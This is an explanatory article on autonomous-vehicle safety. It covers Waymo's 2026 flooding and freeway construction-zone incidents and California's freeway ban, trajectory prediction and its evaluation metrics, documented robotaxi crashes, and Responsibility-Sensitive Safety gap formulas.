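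### San Francisco in November

Waymo had more warning of the storm that reached San Francisco on 18 November. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's AI incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several robotaxis still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

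One of these cars was on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few usable lanes. It had evidently detected something in its way, and it did not drive into deep water. Either it mistook a passable lane for an impassable one, or it judged the lane correctly but failed to move aside. The Machine Record also lists a disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, but does not give enough detail to show whether that car drove into the water.

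Automated cars generally stop when their software cannot determine how to proceed, as Fortune (2025) noted after a power cut left Waymo cars blocking San Francisco streets. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but a storm can make many cars stop at once because they all run similar software. They may then block several roads when emergency vehicles need to get through.

A stop in a traffic lane may not qualify as the safe fallback that level 4 requires. If a Waymo waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 may be the better classification, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

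Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived, ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The forecast combined an atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, with the highest tides of the year. City officials had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel. The pause prevented more robotaxis from being stranded, but it isn't evidence that the cars had become better at judging water.

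### Why cones are harder than walls

Roadworks often change where cars may drive while leaving the surface intact. A car's stored map may still show a closed lane as open, and the painted lines may still lead into it.

Cones also leave room to drive between them. On a 65 mph freeway, US guidance allows crews to place cones about 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a closed lane. The perception system may therefore locate every cone correctly and still detect a wide gap with an empty lane behind it. To stay out of that lane, the software has to treat the cones as a single barrier. If the open lanes are full of slow traffic, a planner designed to make progress and keep large safety margins may even choose the closed one.

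Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The table's first three rows come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, and the last two come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One entry into planned roadworks, past signs closing the ramp |
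| 19 April | Phoenix | Five more entries of the same kind |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass a police traffic break |

### The spring incidents and the software remedy

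According to the recall report, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs. They may have failed to detect the signs, or detected them without linking them to the ramp ahead. Crews had planned the closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away in either case. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

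The Bay Area incidents followed on 18 May. Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. With the first fault, the car might recognise that a lane is closed but wrongly move into it to keep away from a merging lorry. With the second, the car treats the closed lane as open because it has not detected the construction zone or has misinterpreted it. The report does not show how many of the seven cars had each fault.

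In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride on Highway 101 that month, the car went through the cones and then "sped up straight away". The car may have mistaken the closed lane for an ordinary empty one, or it may have been accelerating away from a hazard; his account isn't enough to tell which.

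Seven entries in one day suggest a shared fault more than bad luck, since cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same layout. The report does not include the number of Waymo cars that drove past the same cones correctly, so it gives no error rate. It also does not compare the cars with human drivers, who sometimes enter closed lanes too.

SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had again stopped freeway driving, this time in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The update addressed both possible causes, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

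Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Waymo had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and freeway rides were returning by 29 July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### The police traffic break

The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November presumably had the remedy or later software. That software may have failed to recognise this layout, or recognised the closure and still chosen the wrong path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, has not said publicly which of these happened.

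The next day, a Waymo encountered a traffic break, in which police cars slow or stop all the lanes behind them so that crews can work on the road ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that highway patrol officers were holding traffic on Interstate 280 while others cleared debris. The Waymo came up to the stationary cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo went back to its lane.

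The car probably detected the patrol cars, since it was moving around them at low speed. It seems to have treated them as obstacles with a gap between them, failing to interpret their position as a sign that nobody should pass. However, the hesitation could also mean that the software recognised a possible police blockade but gave it too little weight.

The June remedy may not have covered this situation, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but here the patrol cars were holding traffic back because of debris. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably work out its purpose from the police lights and the line of waiting cars, but software that has learned to respond to police cars only in certain settings may not.

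### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all California freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo may still carry passengers on other streets.

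Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because even if each of the three cars near Burlingame had a one-in-ten chance of a collision, all three would have got through safely 73% of the time. The danger depended largely on where the workers and their equipment were.

The company also suspended freeway rides outside California while it reviewed the cars' performance. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

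To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. To show with 95% confidence, for example, that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures by mistake, Waymo would need about 3,000 test closures without an error. The result would apply only to closures like those in the test, and crews can lay out cones in many ways.

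Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. They can stop a car from entering a closed lane, while the company records what the software was about to do. The DMV has given no date for a decision, and the restriction still appeared to be in force in early December 2026.

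## Predicting what other road users will do

Cars, cyclists and pedestrians move while the planner is choosing a path, so a self-driving car has to estimate where they will go. This stage is called trajectory prediction, and the complaint that self-driving cars cannot judge other drivers is mostly about it.

### From tracked positions to possible paths

A typical predictor works in four steps:

1. Perception supplies a track for each road user, with its type, position, heading and speed, usually ten times a second for the past second or more. A stored map adds the lanes, crossings and traffic lights.
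2. A neural network turns each track and each piece of the map into a list of numbers and combines them. The numbers for a car then also reflect its lane and the cyclist in front of it.
3. The network outputs several future paths for each road user, often six, as points covering the next three to eight seconds.
4. It gives each path a probability.

During training, the program finds the predicted path closest to what the road user did, moves it closer and raises its probability. It leaves the other paths where they are so that they can cover other possibilities. If it moved all six paths towards every recording, they would settle on an average, which would be straight ahead when some road users had turned left and others right.

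### How a good average can hide a missed red light

Researchers usually score a predictor by how far its best path was from the true one. For each path, they average the distance between the predicted and actual positions over T points in time, then keep the smallest average:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖p_k(t) − y(t)‖

Here p_k(t) is the position on path k at time t, and y(t) is the road user's actual position at that time. ADE stands for average displacement error.

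Suppose 1,000 cars approach a red light at 15 metres per second. In 999 of them the driver brakes steadily and stops after five seconds, but one driver continues at the same speed. The distance between that car and a stopping path grows to 37.5 metres after five seconds and averages 12.5 metres over that time. Model A predicts six paths for each car, all of which stop at the light. Model B also predicts six, but one of them runs the light, so it has fewer left to cover the different ways of stopping and predicts those slightly less precisely.

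| Model | Error when the driver stops | Error when the driver runs the light | Average over 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 m | 12.5 m | 0.312 m |
| B | 0.32 m | 0.32 m | 0.320 m |

Model A gets the better score, although it never predicts the one event that could kill somebody.

The measure also ignores the probability a model gives each path. Suppose model C is as precise as A about ordinary stops and also includes an accurate path through the light, but gives that path a probability of one in 10,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000. Its average error is still the lowest of the three, at 0.30 metres. If a collision is 5,000 times as bad as slowing down briefly, slowing down is worthwhile at the true rate but not at model C's estimate.

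Scores that use probabilities have a similar weakness. The usual score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Model C scores 0.0093, and a model with exactly the right probability scores 0.0079. That difference would be easy to overlook, so rare events need separate tests.

### What earlier predictors relied on

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether prediction models depend on road users who should not affect the prediction. Five people watched each 20-second recording from a self-driving car and marked every road user who might have influenced how the car drove. The researchers kept all those marked by at least one person, about 13% of the total, and deleted the rest from the data. Several models then predicted the car's path. The deletions did not change the true path, so a model that relied on the right road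 users should have given the same prediction as before.

Deleting irrelevant road users from the scenes changed the models' errors by 25% to 38% on average. That figure counts improvements as well as losses, so it does not measure how much worse the predictions became. For MultiPath++, one of the leading models of the time, the error fell in 43% of scenes, and the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. More seriously, a few predictions changed drastically, with some errors changing by more than a metre and the largest changes reaching 8 metres. In one scene, the deletion made a model fail to predict a right turn that the car then made.

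Some of the altered predictions ignored the road layout. The models may have been using other cars to infer where the road went, even though they also had a map. But deleting seven-eighths of the road users leaves a scene emptier than most in the training data, which probably explains part of the effect. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the errors changed much less. Deleting parked cars at random during training made a model more accurate and less sensitive to deletions.

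In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) took scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami and bent the road ahead into a curve, a double curve or a series of ripples. Where necessary, they slowed the car's recorded approach so that a human driver could have taken the bend safely. A model called LaneGCN predicted that the car would leave the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the altered ones. Two other learned models made the same prediction in 63% and 82% of the altered scenes, while a rule-based model that followed the middle of the lane never did.

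These percentages are a worst case, because the researchers tried many bends for each scene and kept the one that caused the most trouble. A car on ordinary roads would meet such bends much less often, but the researchers found similar streets in New York where LaneGCN also failed. Further training on the altered scenes reduced the failures by about 30%.

Both studies tested models from 2022 or earlier, so their results no longer show how accurate current models are. Roelofs and colleagues also found that a model became less sensitive to irrelevant road users as its training data grew, and developers now have much more data.

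### Rare events in newer tests

More recent tests collect rare events from real driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 Waymo recordings of the kinds of event that make up less than 0.03% of driving, including cyclists losing control, cars cutting in and drivers breaking the rules at traffic lights. To estimate how rare these events are, the researchers ran their search software on 6.4 million miles of driving. It picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found.

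A model in this test receives camera images and plans the car's own path. The test therefore measures prediction only indirectly. It shows whether the plan suits what other road users are about to do, but not whether the model could output a correct prediction of their actions.

For each scene, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. The test compares a model's path with all three rather than just measuring its distance from the human driver's path, because swerving left and braking may both be good responses to a falling scooter. If the model's path stays close to one of the rated paths, it gets that path's full rating. At normal city speeds, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond those limits the score drops quickly. For example, a path 20% over the limit beside a path rated 10 gets 10 ×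 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4.

Among the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, scores ranged from 7.5 to 8.0. The best, Poutine, is a vision-language model trained with this score as its reward, which may partly explain its lead. Distance from the recorded path predicted the ratings poorly. WayNet, for example, had among the smallest distance errors but a lower rating than most.

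KITScenes LongTail, a German-led dataset, contains 1,000 rare scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on distance alone. A path similar to the expert driver's scores up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0.

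Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested current models on it in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model works through the scene, usually in words, before it plans a path.

| Model | Kind | Score out of 10 | Average distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end, no reasoning | 3.3 | 10.9 m |
| OneVL | Driving model with reasoning | 3.9 | 3.7 m |
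| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.1 | 4.0 m |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.2 | 4.3 m |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 4.4 | 3.9 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.1 | 2.5 m |

Despite the low scores, the typical path was safe but ignored the instruction, for example by going straight where the car should have turned. None of the models had trained on these scenes. The other traffic did not react to the planned path, but the scores correlated moderately (0.59) with those from a simulator in which traffic does react.

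### What crash reports reveal about predictions

Neither test scores nor most crash reports show what happens on the road when a prediction is wrong. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 970 crash reports that companies had filed in California. About 19% described side-on conflicts at intersections and 16% described conflicts during lane changes or merges, situations where safe driving depends heavily on prediction. But the reports record little about how the two road users interacted, so nobody can tell from them how often a prediction was wrong.

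Four crashes are better documented, because official or company reports describe what the software predicted.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the software had recorded.

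| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
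| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave each object a goal based on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's movement, but it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

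Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the woman's earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. Even a simple rule that extended her recent movement in a straight line would probably have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

A correct prediction would have been useful until shortly before the impact. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and had it build up gradually. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software still predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane.

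Uber's system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. By then it was too late to stop, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of a crash.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this assessment itself, for a crash its engineers had already studied closely.

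### Cruise's left turn, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) says the software predicted that this car would turn right into the street the Cruise car was entering. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the intersection. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

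The prediction was consistent with the other car's lane but not with its speed. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a turn was not physically possible at that speed. The formula for bends in the previous section supports this, giving a limit of about 19 mph on dry asphalt for a corner with a radius of 10 metres. But the other driver could still have made the turn by braking hard from about 18 metres before the corner. Cruise's report does not give the car's distance from the corner, so the predicted turn may have been unlikely but possible. A driver going 15 mph over the speed limit may also be more likely than most to ignore lane markings.

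Cruise said its software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. The police considered the other driver most at fault. Federal regulators said the software may "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path", according to NBC San Diego. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of the filing, notes that NHTSA had suggested the recall.

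Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That total is little help in assessing the software's judgement, since very few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in the wrong lane. A better measure would be how often the software correctly predicted what such a car would do, but Cruise did not give that figure.

### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

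On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still calculated that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

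Cummings's article instead says that the model estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise's filing is the more direct source, and The Robot Report also says that the car had recognised the bus as articulated. In both accounts, the car's software gave more weight to an assumption about the bus than to sensor measurements of its rear.

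Tracking hidden objects is usually sensible, since a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. But the estimate of their position should become less certain with time. If a bus slows by 3 metres per second every second, after two seconds it will be 6 metres behind where it would have been at a constant speed. Uber's software discarded past observations too readily, and Cruise's kept using them for too long.

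Cruise updated the software in its 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. The code responsible had been in use since January.

### The towed pickup, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that was facing backwards and angled, partly in a traffic lane and partly in the centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

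Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says that the cars incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between it and the tow truck. Waymo does not say what motion the cars predicted. A vehicle normally moves in the direction it is facing, so the software most likely expected the pickup to move off at an angle and leave the lane clear, when it was actually following the tow truck.

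Both Waymos probably made the same mistake because of a shared software fault, as with the cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January.

### What human drivers notice and miss

Human drivers use more than positions and speeds to predict what others will do. They may notice that another driver is looking down at a phone, that a car's front wheels have begun to turn, or that a pedestrian has hesitated at the kerb. These signs are especially useful just before someone moves, when there is no change yet in their tracked position or speed. A predictor that receives only a list of objects with their positions and speeds cannot use these signs.

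Eye contact probably matters less than people think. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) found that in typical light, more than 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, or see the driver at all from 30 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 30 metres in less than three seconds. At longer distances, people must rely mostly on how the car is moving, and a self-driving car measures that movement more precisely than they can.

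Human drivers also miss many potential hazards. Hazard-perception research measures how early drivers spot a developing danger, and Britain has tested this skill by video in its driving exam since 2002. In a US study, *Using Eye Movements To Evaluate Effects of Driver Age on Risk Perception in a Driving Simulator*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2005) tracked whether drivers looked towards places that could hide a hazard, such as the far side of a lorry stopped at a crossing. New drivers did so about a third of the time, drivers in their twenties about half, and drivers over 60 about two-thirds. Most missed glances do no harm because there is usually nobody behind the lorry.

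Even with time to study a recording, people disagree about which road users are relevant. In the experiment by Roelofs and colleagues, 24% of the road users that the researchers counted as relevant had been marked by only one of the five viewers. Some of those marks may have been overcautious, since viewers were told to include anyone they were unsure about.

Attention is also a problem. In Tempe, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Cummings told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that in a simulator study, drivers' brain activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. The interview includes no figure for how many hazards they missed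 as a result.

### Cummings's argument about judgement

In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings argues that "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". A neural network estimates what is likely from patterns in its training data. Judgement, as she uses the word, also means recognising that information is missing and deciding whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Cummings says current models cannot do this, so they struggle even with basic tasks when conditions differ from their training data. Her examples include Cruise's left turn and robotaxis that drove through active firefighting scenes.

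In the Physics Today interview, she adds that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", as asking a chatbot the same question twice shows. The chatbot example is weaker evidence about driving. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because the software picks words at random according to the network's probabilities. A trajectory predictor can pass its probabilities directly to the planner, and it normally produces the same ones from the same data.

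The left turn showed bad judgement, but better probabilities might have prevented it. To use invented figures, suppose 95% of cars in a right-turn lane turn right. Just before the corner, only 1% of the cars that will turn are still doing 40 mph, compared with half of those that will go straight. Out of 10,000 cars, 345 would approach at that speed, of which 95 would turn and 250 would go straight. A car doing 40 mph would therefore have a 72% chance of going straight, which is also what a sensible driver would expect it to do.

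If a model's training data includes only three cars that sped along a turn lane and went straight on, its estimate of the probability that another car will do the same may be badly wrong, but it will look just as precise as one based on 3,000 cars. Cummings is right that a single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Engineers can partly compensate by training several networks and comparing their predictions, which tend to differ more in unfamiliar scenes. Comparing them does not help if the networks all make the same mistake.

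Software can also check its own recent predictions. The towed pickup stayed at the same odd angle as it moved. If the Waymo software kept predicting that the pickup would drive off in the direction it faced, each prediction would have proved wrong within a second or so. After several errors, the Waymo car could have allowed for a wider range of movements and kept its distance, without having to work out what the object was.

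In Tempe, the software made too little use of probabilities. It treated each new label as certain, although the label had changed many times in a few seconds. If it had kept a one-in-three probability that the object was a pedestrian, along with her earlier positions, its predictions could still have included a path across the car's lane. These crashes therefore support Cummings's claim that the systems did not detect when their estimates were unreliable, but they do not show that software using probabilities is incapable of doing so.

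Newer systems also use some of the cues that human drivers do. In 2022, Waymo described how its software estimates the positions of a person's joints, which can help it interpret a cyclist's hand signal or the gestures of someone directing traffic. But a system that can read gestures may still not understand why the police have stopped everyone, as shown by the car that edged towards a gap between patrol cars on Interstate 280.

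Vision-language models can describe this kind of context, but their driving often does not match the description. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a model's written output gave a closure on the right side of its lane as the reason to slow down and steer slightly left, but its planned path went straight on at the same speed. Depending on the model, the written output and the planned path disagreed on at least one of four steering and speed actions in 50% to 97% of scenes. Individual actions matched between 50% and 77% of the time.

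For eight of the ten models, the written actions were usually better than the planned path, and converting those actions directly into a path raised the score. These models wrote a reasonable response but planned a path that didn't carry it out. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten, the path was usually better than the written actions, and hiding the written reasoning from the part that plans the path barely changed the score. The text such a model writes about a scene is therefore poor evidence of how well it will drive through it.

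## Leaving room for other drivers' mistakes

A self-driving car can cope with a wrong prediction if it has enough room to stop. Planners therefore keep margins, such as a gap to the car in front. The margin needed depends on how hard each car can brake and on the worst driving by others that the planner allows for.

### A formula for the safe gap

The best-known rules for setting margins come from Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and automated driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

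No car can make itself completely safe. On a motorway, a car with others in front, behind and on both sides has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets a lower goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should be able to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Under its five rules, the car must stay clear of the vehicle in front, merge with care, never force its right of way, slow down where the view is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

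The first rule becomes a formula for the shortest safe gap, d, between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
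- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second and the rear car takes half a second to respond. The rear car might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared before it responds and will then brake at 4 at least, while the front car might brake at 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then needs up to 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe gap is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 metres.

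Whenever the gap becomes shorter than d, RSS requires the rear car to start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. This prevents a collision because the gap must shrink to d before the cars can collide, and d is by definition long enough for the rear car to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof.

The rule applies to any kind of planner, so engineers can use it to check a neural network's output and override a plan that breaks it. But the proof assumes that perception has measured the gap and the speeds correctly, so the formula gives no protection if the software has missed the car in front.

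The original formula also misses one kind of crash, as *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out. The formula compares where the two cars end up, but a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 10 and braking at 2. If the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula gives a gap of 26.6 metres, but the cars would touch unless the gap was at least 29.1 metres. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

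### How the assumptions change the answer

The table gives the safe gap at 15 metres per second with a half-second response. The accelerations are in metres per second every second.

| Assumption | a | b | B | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, both cars brake equally hard | 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 m |
| Dry road, rear car brakes half as hard | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 m |
| Dry road, front car might stop instantly | 3 | 4 | No limit | 42 m |
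| Ice under both cars | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 45 m |
| Ice under the rear car only | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 144 m |

The gap on ice is only 45 metres because the formula assumes the front car will slide too. If the front car has studded tyres or reaches a gritted patch, the rear car needs 144 metres. A rear car that kept to the dry-road gap of 28 metres would hit the front car at about 30 mph.

At higher speeds the range is even wider. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The rear car needed 40.5 metres when both cars had good grip, but 695 metres when it was on ice and the front car was not. Other drivers would not tolerate a 695-metre gap on a warm summer day.

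One proposed solution is to divide the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own worst case. A car might use one set of limits on flat, dry asphalt and switch to another as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, before it has detected any ice. The proof holds within each set, but the car may choose the wrong set. If it selects "dry" on an icy road, it loses the guarantee.

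*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a car's driving limits adapted to the conditions. Every two seconds, a vision-language model classified the road surface, weather and light from the front camera image, and the software set the car's limits to match. In one test, a car ahead braked hard to a stop on a snowy road. The simulated car succeeded in all 18 runs with adaptive limits, compared with 9 of 18 when its limits were fixed for a dry road in good visibility.

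In most of the failures, the car left its lane rather than having a rear-end collision, because braking and steering use the same grip. On the simulated snow, the tyres could provide about 2 metres per second squared. A car taking a bend of 60 metres' radius at 10 metres per second uses 1.7 of that to turn, which leaves only about 1 for braking, since the two forces act at right angles. A planner that uses only the distance to the car in front does not account for this limit.

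The perfect score is partly due to an easy test of perception. Yang and colleagues had trained the model on 8,448 images from the same simulator, and it then got all four of its labels right in 98.3% of test images, compared with 42.5% without that training. A real road could easily differ more from the training images than the simulated road did.

### Why a car cannot guard against everything

Larger margins reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If 5-metre-long cars travel at 15 metres per second with 28-metre gaps between them, each lane can carry about 1,640 cars an hour. With 42-metre gaps, it can carry about 1,150.

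Merging is harder still. To join a lane of traffic moving at 15 metres per second, a 5-metre car that must keep 28 metres clear both in front and behind needs a 61-metre space. On a busy road where drivers leave 25 metres, it might not be able to merge until traffic thins. If the planner also assumes that the driver behind might accelerate and never brake, no space is long enough.

The same problem affects a turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car 100 metres away at 15 metres per second will arrive in 6.7 seconds, which is enough time for a turn that takes five. But if its driver accelerates by 3 metres per second every second, it will arrive in 4.6 seconds. A planner designed to be safe even in that case has to wait for a much larger gap, though very few drivers would accelerate towards a car crossing in front of them.

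RSS limits the mistakes that the car must allow for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a lane change must never make anyone else slow down, because a car that followed it would block traffic and confuse other drivers. They want regulators to set the values in the formula, since they determine what a driver may assume about other people. Setting these values requires a choice about acceptable risk, which can't be derived mathematically. A car can follow RSS perfectly and still crash when somebody behaves worse than the limits allow.

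A child could run out from behind any parked car, but a planner that always assumed this would barely move. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the planner could use context, treating this as unlikely in the middle of the night, more likely when children are playing nearby, and very likely after a ball has rolled into the road.

### Planning for how others will react

People usually merge into dense traffic by getting another driver to make room. They signal, move towards the edge of the lane and see whether the driver behind slows down.

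A planner cannot do this if it treats its predictions of other cars as fixed. If the next car is likely to keep its speed, the gap stays closed in every plan and the robotaxi waits. An interactive planner predicts the other driver's response to each action the robotaxi might take. It scores the likely result of each action, takes the first small step of the best one, then repeats the calculation with the other driver's actual response.

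As an invented example, suppose 5% of drivers would make room for a car that waits, and 70% for one that signals and edges over. The robotaxi's chance of getting in ahead of one of the next three drivers is 14% if it waits and 97% if it signals and edges over. The robotaxi also needs less space once a driver has responded. If the driver behind slows from 15 to 12 metres per second, the safe gap behind the robotaxi falls from 28 metres to 15, on the same assumptions as before. The total space needed falls from 61 metres to 48, and a 25-metre gap widening at 3 metres per second reaches 48 metres in about eight seconds.

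The planner PLUTO scored much higher when Canevaro and colleagues let the simulated traffic respond to it, which shows that other drivers' reactions matter a great deal. But the experiment did not test whether a planner can predict those reactions.

A planner that overestimates how many drivers will give way will cut some of them off. Its predictions may also be wrong because drivers who know that a robotaxi will always brake may be less willing to let it in than the drivers in its training data. Interactive planning therefore works best with a separate rule about margins. The robotaxi can signal for space when it predicts that a driver will give way, but it should cross the lane line only once the space is there.

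### How fast a good driver reacts

Even a car that keeps a sensible margin may have to brake in an emergency. To judge whether it braked soon enough, engineers need to know how soon a good human driver would have braked.

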